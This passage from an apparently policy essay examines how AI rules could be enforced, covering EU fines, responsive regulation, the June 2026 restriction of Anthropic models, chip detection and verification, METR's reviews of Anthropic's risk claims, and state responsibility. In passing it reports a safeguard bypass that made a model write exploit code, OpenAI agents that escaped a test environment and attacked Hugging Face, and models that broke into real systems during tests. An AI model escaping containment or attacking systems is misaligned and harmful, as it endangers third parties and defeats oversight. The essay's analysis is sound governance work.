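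The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce those risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These continuing duties mostly concern governance, and a firm can breach them years after its training run ended.

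Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks either kind of rule, or that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, it is €15 million, and this group includes the well-funded start-ups that California's main duties do not cover.

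When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the amount proportionate. It also takes into account commitments the developer has made to it or under an official code of practice. The lack of a points table lets the Commission deal with unusual cases, but it also means that a developer can't calculate how much it would save by reporting itself. The American formula makes that saving fairly clear.

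The Act reverses the outcome for our two firms. Firm A would have to notify the Commission about its run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but starting early would not be an offence because the Act requires no approval. Firm B's largest model, at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above the European threshold. If Firm B offers that model in Europe, its neglect of the agents could breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. A law that covers both acts and governance can therefore still miss either firm. To catch both, it would have to require developers to get approval and to keep working controls.

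### Responsive regulation

The American formula is based on a firm's behaviour around one offence. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that each penalty should depend on how the firm responded to the last one. They pictured the regulator's powers as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. The regulator starts low, moves up if the firm resists and comes down again if it reforms.

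Ayres and Braithwaite start from the fact that managers obey the law for different reasons. Some obey because they think it is right, and a regulator that begins by prosecuting them loses their goodwill. Others obey only when breaking the law would leave them worse off, and they will exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. Since the regulator can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with, it should try cooperation first and see how the manager responds. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on game theory, where "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) does well when the same players meet repeatedly.

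The middle of the pyramid matters because the penalty at the top is so drastic. A regulator whose only power is to close a business will rarely use it over an ordinary breach, and the business knows that. The threat of a smaller penalty is credible, and smaller penalties make the threat of closure more credible too, because everyone can see the regulator moving towards it in steps.

AI fits this theory imperfectly. Ten thousand chips could finish a sizeable illegal training run in 17 days, which is too little time to spend a month on each enforcement step. A first breach might also be catastrophic. If a model were helping people to make biological weapons, starting with a friendly letter would be reckless. Regulators could sensibly adapt the theory by basing the first step on how serious the breach is, then raising or lowering penalties depending on how the firm responds.

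The regulator would first order Firm A to stop the run that day. If the firm refused, the regulator could order its data centre to cut off the computing power. Firm B might get 30 days to put monitoring in place. If it missed that deadline, it might face a daily fine, then a limit on how many agents it could run, and finally a suspension of its services.

Frequent contact between officials and a handful of large companies may also make the officials too friendly to impose the harsher sanctions higher up the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information the regulator has and a place in the negotiations. That would be difficult in AI, where some of the information would be dangerous to share, but a small group of outside experts with security clearance might fill that role.

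### The shutdown of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted two of the country's most capable models without any such series of steps. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) recounts that within about a day, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

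The order concerned foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The legal ground was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell a particular company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for some export. The letter cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found serious problems with the department's position:

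- The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere.
- The statute it cited allows interim controls on emerging technology, but neither it nor the regulation establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.
- Giving a foreigner technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access was not a release, and a user of Fable 5 sees its answers without ever seeing its parameters.

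The government's best reply is that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. But export law assumes that something moves from one country to another. A hosted model's parameters stay on American servers, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June.

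The government itself ended the restrictions in two stages. By 27 June Lutnick had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, but Fable 5 remained restricted, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with officials and trained a better classifier, a program that detects and blocks certain requests, to stop the behaviour Amazon had reported. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

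The letter created a new licence requirement rather than punishing a breach of an existing rule, so it was not strictly a sanction, but it is still good evidence for having middle steps. The technical change that preceded the lifting of the requirement was narrow, and the partial clearance for cyber defenders showed that officials did not have to choose between full access and none. The letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", according to an Anthropic statement that Rasser quoted. With the right powers, officials could have given Anthropic those details, ordered it to block the kind of request at issue within a few days, and limited security work to vetted customers in the meantime. A lawyer in Madrid who used Fable 5 to compare contracts could then have kept using it.

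In the government's defence, officials may not have known on 12 June how serious the weakness was, and Anthropic may have fixed it faster because its main products were offline. Those are good reasons for an emergency order that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless the government produces evidence, but much weaker reasons for one lasting 18 days.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose. Critics would expect the industry to capture the agency or politicians to misuse it. He replies that the present system is more vulnerable to both. In June, an unvalidated report from another AI developer led the government to shut down Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since at least March, so some observers would see the order as retaliation. Published criteria and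 a duty to give reasons would have protected the government from that suspicion, and would have protected Anthropic if the order was in fact retaliatory.

### Registration and licences

A national register of models would give the government a clearer legal ground for such orders. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes one that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023. Before offering an advanced model in a country, the developer would tell the government how much computation and data and how many parameters it had used. It would also disclose where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The disclosures would be confidential, and the model would not have to meet any standard.

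The main offences would be specific acts, such as selling an unregistered model or filing a false or incomplete disclosure. Buying an unregistered model would also be an offence, and businesses that didn't check a model's registration before buying it would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work in the country. A foreign developer might ignore an American fine, but it would have to register to sell to American customers, because they could not ignore the penalties for buying an unregistered model.

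The register could also act as an off-switch. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of models likely to share it, and businesses would have to stop using them. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check a model's registration every time it sent the model a request.

In June 2026, a register would have let officials act against the models directly, without arguing that answering a question is an export. It would not by itself have made the response more proportionate, because suspending a registration cuts off every business that relies on the model, which is almost what happened anyway. A good law would let the government suspend a model for one kind of use, or for new customers only. Suspension would also do little about models that a developer trains and uses only internally, unless the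 law required the developer to register those too.

Licences go further, because a developer must meet standards before it gets one and keep meeting them afterwards. They suit responsive regulation, since a regulator can attach conditions and tighten them one at a time. Firm B's licence might allow 500 agents until its monitoring worked, and 5,000 after that. If the firm ran 600 before then, the regulator could punish that specific breach without having to prove that the firm's governance was generally poor.

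The disadvantages of licensing are delay and favouritism. A firm loses money while it waits for a licence, as Firm A did, and officials can approve their friends' applications faster. The threat of permanently revoking the licence of one of the largest developers is also barely credible, since millions of businesses would lose a service they depend on. Regulators would therefore have to rely mostly on the lesser conditions. A government could start with registration, a cheap way to learn which models exist, and reserve licences for the few firms whose spending or abilities justify the trouble.

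### Cosmetic compliance

Compliance that exists only on paper becomes a bigger problem when it can earn a firm a lower penalty. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct, and that they might serve largely as window dressing that lowered firms' liability. A developer that expected a $100 million discount on its penalty might spend $10 million a year on such a programme. The discount would then weaken deterrence and reward the firms with the best lawyers.

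The American record suggests that judges do not readily accept a firm's claim that its compliance programme is effective. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that of the 36 organisations sentenced under the formula in the 2025 fiscal year, only one had an effective compliance programme, while 15 received credit for cooperating and accepting responsibility. A firm usually loses the credit for its compliance programme if a senior manager took part in the offence, as happened to Firm A, and it also loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence.

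That figure is less reassuring than it looks. Courts almost never grant the discount, so it can't be much of an incentive to build a good compliance programme, though many of the firms were probably too small to have one. The figures also leave out cases that prosecutors settled without a conviction. The US Department of Justice considers a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges, so a large firm with an impressive programme may never go to court. If cosmetic programmes help firms, they probably do so in private negotiations with prosecutors.

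An AI regime could reduce the problem by giving the largest discounts for conduct that is hard to fake. The American formula already does this to some extent, since self-reporting earns 5 points and a programme only 3. Self-reporting is hard to fake because the regulator can check whether a developer disclosed its illegal run before an investigation was imminent. Credit for a programme should depend on records from before the offence that show it had changed something. The regulator should also publish its reasons for every discount, including those it agrees in settlements, so that competitors and the public can complain about generous ones.

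## Can outsiders detect and prove a violation?

Even a large penalty discount gives a firm little reason to report its own violation unless it thinks someone might find out anyway. The chance of discovery depends on the violation. A large training run needs thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small town, so outsiders can look for it without the firm's permission. Evidence of bad governance is mostly in internal documents, software logs and employees' memories. Outsiders see it only if the firm gives them access, the law requires it to, or an insider discloses it.

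### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks. Inspectors must stop anyone from using monitored chips for a prohibited run, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Watching declared chips is the easiest task, because inspectors know where the chips are and can cut the power if other measures fail. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, or halt production in the worst case.

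As the legal limit on computation falls, finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail, because smaller training runs fit into smaller buildings and there are far more of those to search. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched thoroughly would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, although an owner's name does not always lead to an address. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

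A million chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold for a ban in the proposals discussed earlier, in about a month. If they were all in one place, they would need about 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be very hard to miss. The main difficulty is detecting smaller groups of chips.

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. The main clue is the cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. In the table, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples.

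| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

Satellites alone could not enforce the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because they might well miss a site with 1,000 chips, which could break the ban in a month. A ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach that limit, and 10,000 chips would need nine and a half months in a building that satellites can identify.

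Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

A government that hid its chips would make the search even harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. If governments track new chips properly, inspectors need to search only once, when the treaty begins, and any chips they miss will gradually wear out.

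### Proving what the chips did

Finding a data centre doesn't prove a violation, because chips that can train a model can also run one for customers. Inspectors can sometimes rule out a violation from the number of chips and how long they ran. A thousand chips running for ten days perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below a limit of 10²⁴ even if all of it was training. If the chips have run long enough to exceed the limit, inspectors need to know what the chips were used for.

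Nobody currently checks developers' figures independently. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on what developers report. Researchers have built programs that recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. These programs were 95% accurate in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, but no one has systematically tested such programs against operators trying to evade them.

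Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 10 are illegal training runs and 990 are legal work of other kinds, and the program misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the illegal runs and about 50 of the legal jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs would be legal. A flag would be enough evidence to justify a visit but far too little to justify a fine.

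Inspectors could get much stronger evidence by repeating parts of the training, a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training in each from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the copy saved at its end. This shows that the developer has described the declared run accurately.

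To find an undeclared run, the inspector also has to add up all the declared jobs and compare the total with the time the chips were running. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so an unexplained gap of that size would be serious. If the law required data centres to keep these records, a missing log would itself be an offence, and inspectors would not have to arrive during the run.

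A meter on each chip would make this simpler. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. The tools that treaty inspectors most need are generally the least mature. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because tamper-proof hardware may not be achievable.

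### Whether the threshold still tracks danger

Even perfect proof of a training run's size would be of limited use if small runs could produce dangerous models. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months, or improving a little under threefold a year. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. Both figures predate the AI systems that now do much of the research, so the current rate may well be higher.

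If the compute needed to train a given model falls fourfold a year, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025, when MIRI published its draft, would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP in November 2027. By the spring of 2029 it would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not need anyone's approval under the draft. A training job that fills a 10-megawatt site today would need about 0.6 megawatts two years later, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

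Reinforcement learning makes training computation harder to count. After initial training, a model might attempt a million programming problems while another program checks its answers, and the developer then adjusts the model towards whatever worked. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which can look to an inspector like serving customers. OpenAI's o1-mini was an early example of what this kind of training could do. In 2024 it scored 70% on a well-known American school mathematics competition, while o1-preview, a larger and more expensive model, scored 45%. The MIRI draft rightly counts all later training towards the total, but inspectors would still have to distinguish it from ordinary use.

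A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Limits on training don't cover this computation. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10²⁴ FLOP to produce 5 trillion tokens. A developer could use that much on a single scientific problem without training anything.

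Many small models working together raise a similar problem, since each can be well under the limit. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because there were so many of them and they had escaped their test environment. A training limit doesn't control how many agents run or whether they can access other systems.

Limits on undeclared chips should hold up better than limits on training, because running models to produce long answers, make repeated attempts or work in large groups of agents also requires chips. Better methods will eventually weaken a chip limit, but an inspector who finds 5,000 undeclared chips does not have to work out whether they were used for training or for running models.

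A regulator could also keep lowering the training threshold, but it would need to know how fast methods were improving, and developers share little of that information. When METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but it means even a rule about FLOP may come to depend on what developers are willing to show outsiders.

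### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is also the best recent evidence on whether outsiders can judge a developer's governance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic was "very unlikely". An inspector can count chips but has no comparable way to check such a claim.

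In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

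Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version also contained examples that the company had left out of the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on published documents, as California's law largely does, would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. The review would be useful evidence for penalising a firm for inadequate monitoring, but it would probably clear a firm accused of creating a high risk of catastrophe.

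METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data about AI's role in the company's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In California a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so a prosecutor would be very interested in such a finding. But even with unusually good access, METR found only that a crossing was plausible, which is far short of proof.

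Violations are hard to detect and prove partly because developers' claims are hard to test. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, an AI standards body would first need to tell firms what evidence to produce, such as the share of deliberately planted attacks that their monitoring catches.

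Others doubt that METR could hold Anthropic to account even with better evidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the staff and independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to decline the audit. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of independence, but the objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank, by comparison, cannot veto its supervisor's report. If findings are to lead to penalties, the law will have to give evaluators the right to enter and to publish, with an independent official deciding what must stay secret.

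### Employees as witnesses

Employees can help prove either kind of violation, but their evidence is easier to use when it concerns a hidden training run. An engineer who knows about an undeclared data centre can give inspectors an address to check, whereas one who thinks the safety team has lost its influence can offer only emails and an opinion, which managers will dispute. Small sites, which satellites miss, also have fewer employees who could report them.

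OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how exposed inside witnesses are. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in August. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

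Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made it harder to disagree openly about safety.

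Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, and both sides could be partly right, because an employee might break a confidentiality policy by giving an evaluator information it needed. This ambiguity would be a serious problem under a governance-based regime, because the regulator would depend on conversations that a firm could later describe as leaks.

Existing protections may not cover employees who talk to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not those who report them to a private evaluator such as METR. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a simple improvement. Letting evaluators read the logs and search the files themselves would be better still, because no employee would have to decide alone what to show them.

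### False accusations and missed violations

Outsiders have made both kinds of mistake in Iraq, missing a real violation and later alleging one that did not exist. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. In 2003 the United States insisted that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons. UN inspectors made about 700 visits without finding any stockpiles. The United States invaded anyway, and its own teams later found none either.

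A false accusation about a training run is relatively easy to correct if the accused cooperates. A cryptocurrency miner may use as much electricity as an AI developer, but can show an inspector the machines. However, governments might act before the inspector arrives. Under the MIRI draft, the ultimate response is military force, so a mistake could be far worse than an unfair fine. A pattern of electricity use should be enough to justify asking for an explanation, and perhaps an inspection, but trade restrictions should require records or physical evidence from the site.

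A firm accused of bad governance will find it harder to clear its name than one accused of a specific act, because it and the regulator may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether its controls were adequate. Unconventional firms are most at risk. A developer that monitors its agents with other AI systems might be safer than one with a large team of human reviewers, yet look worse to an inspector with a conventional checklist.

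Missed violations are probably much more common in governance, and even a firm that tries hard can overlook its own failures. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which the models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

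An outside review can therefore uncover incidents before the reviewers read anything, because the firm has to collect the evidence. But it would be unfair to treat every unreported incident as concealment. A governance law could reasonably punish a firm that never searched its records, or that found an incident and didn't report it, and be more lenient with one that searched carefully and missed an incident.

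### Trial inspections

Governments could measure many of these errors before imposing any penalties. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a partial model. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. These competitors were willing to let the same outsiders examine them, at least when no penalty could follow.

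To test whether inspectors can detect training runs, the government of a volunteer country might give a neutral referee a sealed list of 30 data centres of about the same size. Inspectors would then try to find all 30 without seeing the list. If they succeeded, the true miss rate for sites of that size would probably be below 10%, because inspectors who missed one site in ten would have only a 4% chance of finding all 30. Repeating the trial with smaller sites would show where detection starts to fail, and give negotiators a much better basis for choosing a threshold than a single study of satellite images. The trial should also include some cryptocurrency mines and ordinary server halls, to measure false alarms.

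To test a governance standard, two teams could inspect the same developer independently. If one recommended a heavy fine and the other found nothing wrong, the standard would be too vague to base sanctions on. The developer could also agree to switch off a few alerts in a test system to see whether either team noticed. A third team could use only public documents, to show how much the non-public evidence changes the findings.

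Volunteers in a trial inspection are likely to be more helpful than a government or firm with something to hide, so inspectors would probably do worse in a real one. Failures in a trial are therefore especially informative, because inspectors who cannot find a 1,000-chip site in a friendly country have little chance of finding one in a hostile country.

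## Who is punished when a private firm breaks the rule?

Once inspectors have proved that a private developer carried out an illegal training run, governments must decide whom to punish. A treaty binds states, so governments must work out whether the developer's home country has broken it. If they penalise the company instead, the penalty falls on people such as its shareholders, employees and customers, most of whom will have had nothing to do with the run.

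### When a firm's conduct counts as the state's

International lawyers start from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as existing law. The official commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), starts from the principle that private conduct does not count as conduct by the state. So an illegal training run at a private laboratory is not in itself an illegal act by the laboratory's government.

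Article 8 makes an exception if the firm acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This is hard to prove. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and helped them select targets. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held the United States responsible for that support but not for the contras' atrocities in general, because nobody had proved that American officials had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. A war crimes tribunal later thought "overall control" of an armed group should be enough, but the ICJ rejected that test in 2007.

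By this standard, a government could give a laboratory subsidies, cheap electricity and military contracts without becoming responsible for its illegal training run. Owning the laboratory would not make the government responsible either. When Iran's state oil company seized property, an international tribunal declined to treat the seizure as an act of Iran because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to order it. The government would be responsible if an official had told the laboratory to start the run, but other governments would need a document or a witness to show that.

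Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the occupation became Iran's act once the government endorsed it and decided to prolong it. According to the United Nations commentary, approval alone is not normally enough, because the state has to accept the conduct as its own. A minister's praise for an illegal model would probably not meet this test, but a government might meet it by taking over the model and using it in its army.

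Treaties can set a stricter rule. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear responsibility for what private companies do in space, and under a 1972 convention a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution. Governments therefore license private launches, and many require operators to buy insurance. An AI treaty could make states liable in the same way, which would give them a strong reason to supervise developers. But the United States and China would be the hardest to persuade, because they have the most AI laboratories and would take on the largest risk.

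### The state's own duty of care

A government that did not direct a firm may still have failed to supervise it. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures against harm by private actors under its control. A government that neglects this duty is itself in breach, and nobody has to prove that it gave the firm orders.

The most detailed account of the duty comes from deep-sea mining. A company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, had sponsored a company and feared it could not afford to pay for a serious accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an advisory opinion, which the tribunal gave in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

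The judges held that a sponsoring state is not liable for every violation by its company. Under the seabed treaty it has to pay only if it failed to take proper care and that failure caused damage. They also explained what proper care involves:

- The state must have laws and administrative measures, including enforcement. A contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders could not easily check it.
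- It must keep those measures under review, because what was careful once may become inadequate as knowledge improves.
- It must take more care over riskier activities.
- It must act on plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is incomplete.

These would be sensible standards for AI, where the evidence is usually incomplete and precautions are often out of date within a year. If they applied, the voluntary White House accord would not be enough on its own. But the judges were interpreting a treaty that expressly calls for laws and regulations, and no comparable treaty exists for AI.

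In July 2025 the ICJ used similar reasoning in its advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court answered that the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate the companies, for example by not passing laws to limit their emissions. It also held that a state can be responsible even if its breach causes no harm, although compensation requires a causal link to some damage. A government with a similar duty over AI could therefore be in breach before a dangerous laboratory had caused any harm.

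Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion creates no direct international obligations for businesses. The opinion also confirms that states have climate duties even if they are outside the climate treaties, so leaving the Paris Agreement may not free the United States from them. A due diligence duty can therefore bind a government that never agreed to it, but only if the duty already exists in customary law. For the climate, the Court could rely on a long-established duty to prevent serious environmental harm across borders.

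Much less international law applies to AI. An older rule forbids states from knowingly letting people use their territory to violate other states' rights. A government that knew AI agents in data centres on its territory were attacking foreign hospitals would have difficulty defending its inaction. But governments disagree about how far that rule applies to computer networks, and no accepted rule requires them to limit training runs or make developers monitor their agents.

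### Countermeasures and lawful pressure

A state injured by another's breach may respond with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending tariff cuts it had promised the offender. The International Law Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* sets strict conditions. The target state must already have committed a breach, or the retaliating state is itself breaking the law. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, avoid force, be reversible as far as possible and end when the other state complies.

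Bad governance can therefore justify countermeasures only if some rule requires good governance. Nobody monitors Firm B's agents. Suppose its home government has never required developers to monitor anything. Other governments may think this reckless, but without a treaty on the subject they cannot suspend their own obligations in response. If a treaty required its members to pass a monitoring law and this government had not passed one, the breach would be easy to show.

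Firm A's unapproved training run is a clearer offence, but it may give other states less to complain about. If its government finds the run, stops it and fines the firm, the government has probably done all that due diligence requires. Under a treaty that demanded only reasonable care, the state would not be in breach, so other states would have no ground for countermeasures.

Governments can apply pressure that is unfriendly but lawful, which international lawyers call retorsion. They can withdraw aid, limit diplomatic contacts or refuse to sell chips, unless they have promised not to. They can do this even if the other state has broken no rule, so they do not have to prove a breach. A government that dislikes how another supervises its laboratories will therefore find it much simpler to withhold chips than to justify countermeasures. Trade agreements limit this freedom, but most of them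 have exceptions for national security.

Countermeasures are also a poor way to punish. Their purpose is to make a state comply, so they must stop when it does, even if it gained a year's lead in AI by breaking the rule. A treaty meant to impose a lasting penalty has to provide for one. It should also specify who may respond, because a dangerous training run abroad may not have injured anyone yet. In the climate opinion, the ICJ held that states owe some duties to all other states, any of which can demand that a breach stop. The law is unsettled on whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures, a practice the Commission called "embryonic" in its commentary.

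### Finding fault in a company

National law can punish the firm directly, but a company has no mind of its own, so lawmakers have to decide whose behaviour makes it guilty. The United States, Australia and Britain have decided this differently. To compare their rules, suppose an engineer at Firm A bypasses a control and starts an illegal training run to help the firm overtake a competitor.

To convict Firm A, American federal prosecutors would have to show that the engineer committed the offence in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the firm. The firm would then be guilty even if it had forbidden the run. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local fund for attracting conventions. Managers had told the agent not to do this, but the court upheld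 the company's conviction. A firm's governance matters mainly when prosecutors decide whether to charge it and when judges apply the Sentencing Guidelines.

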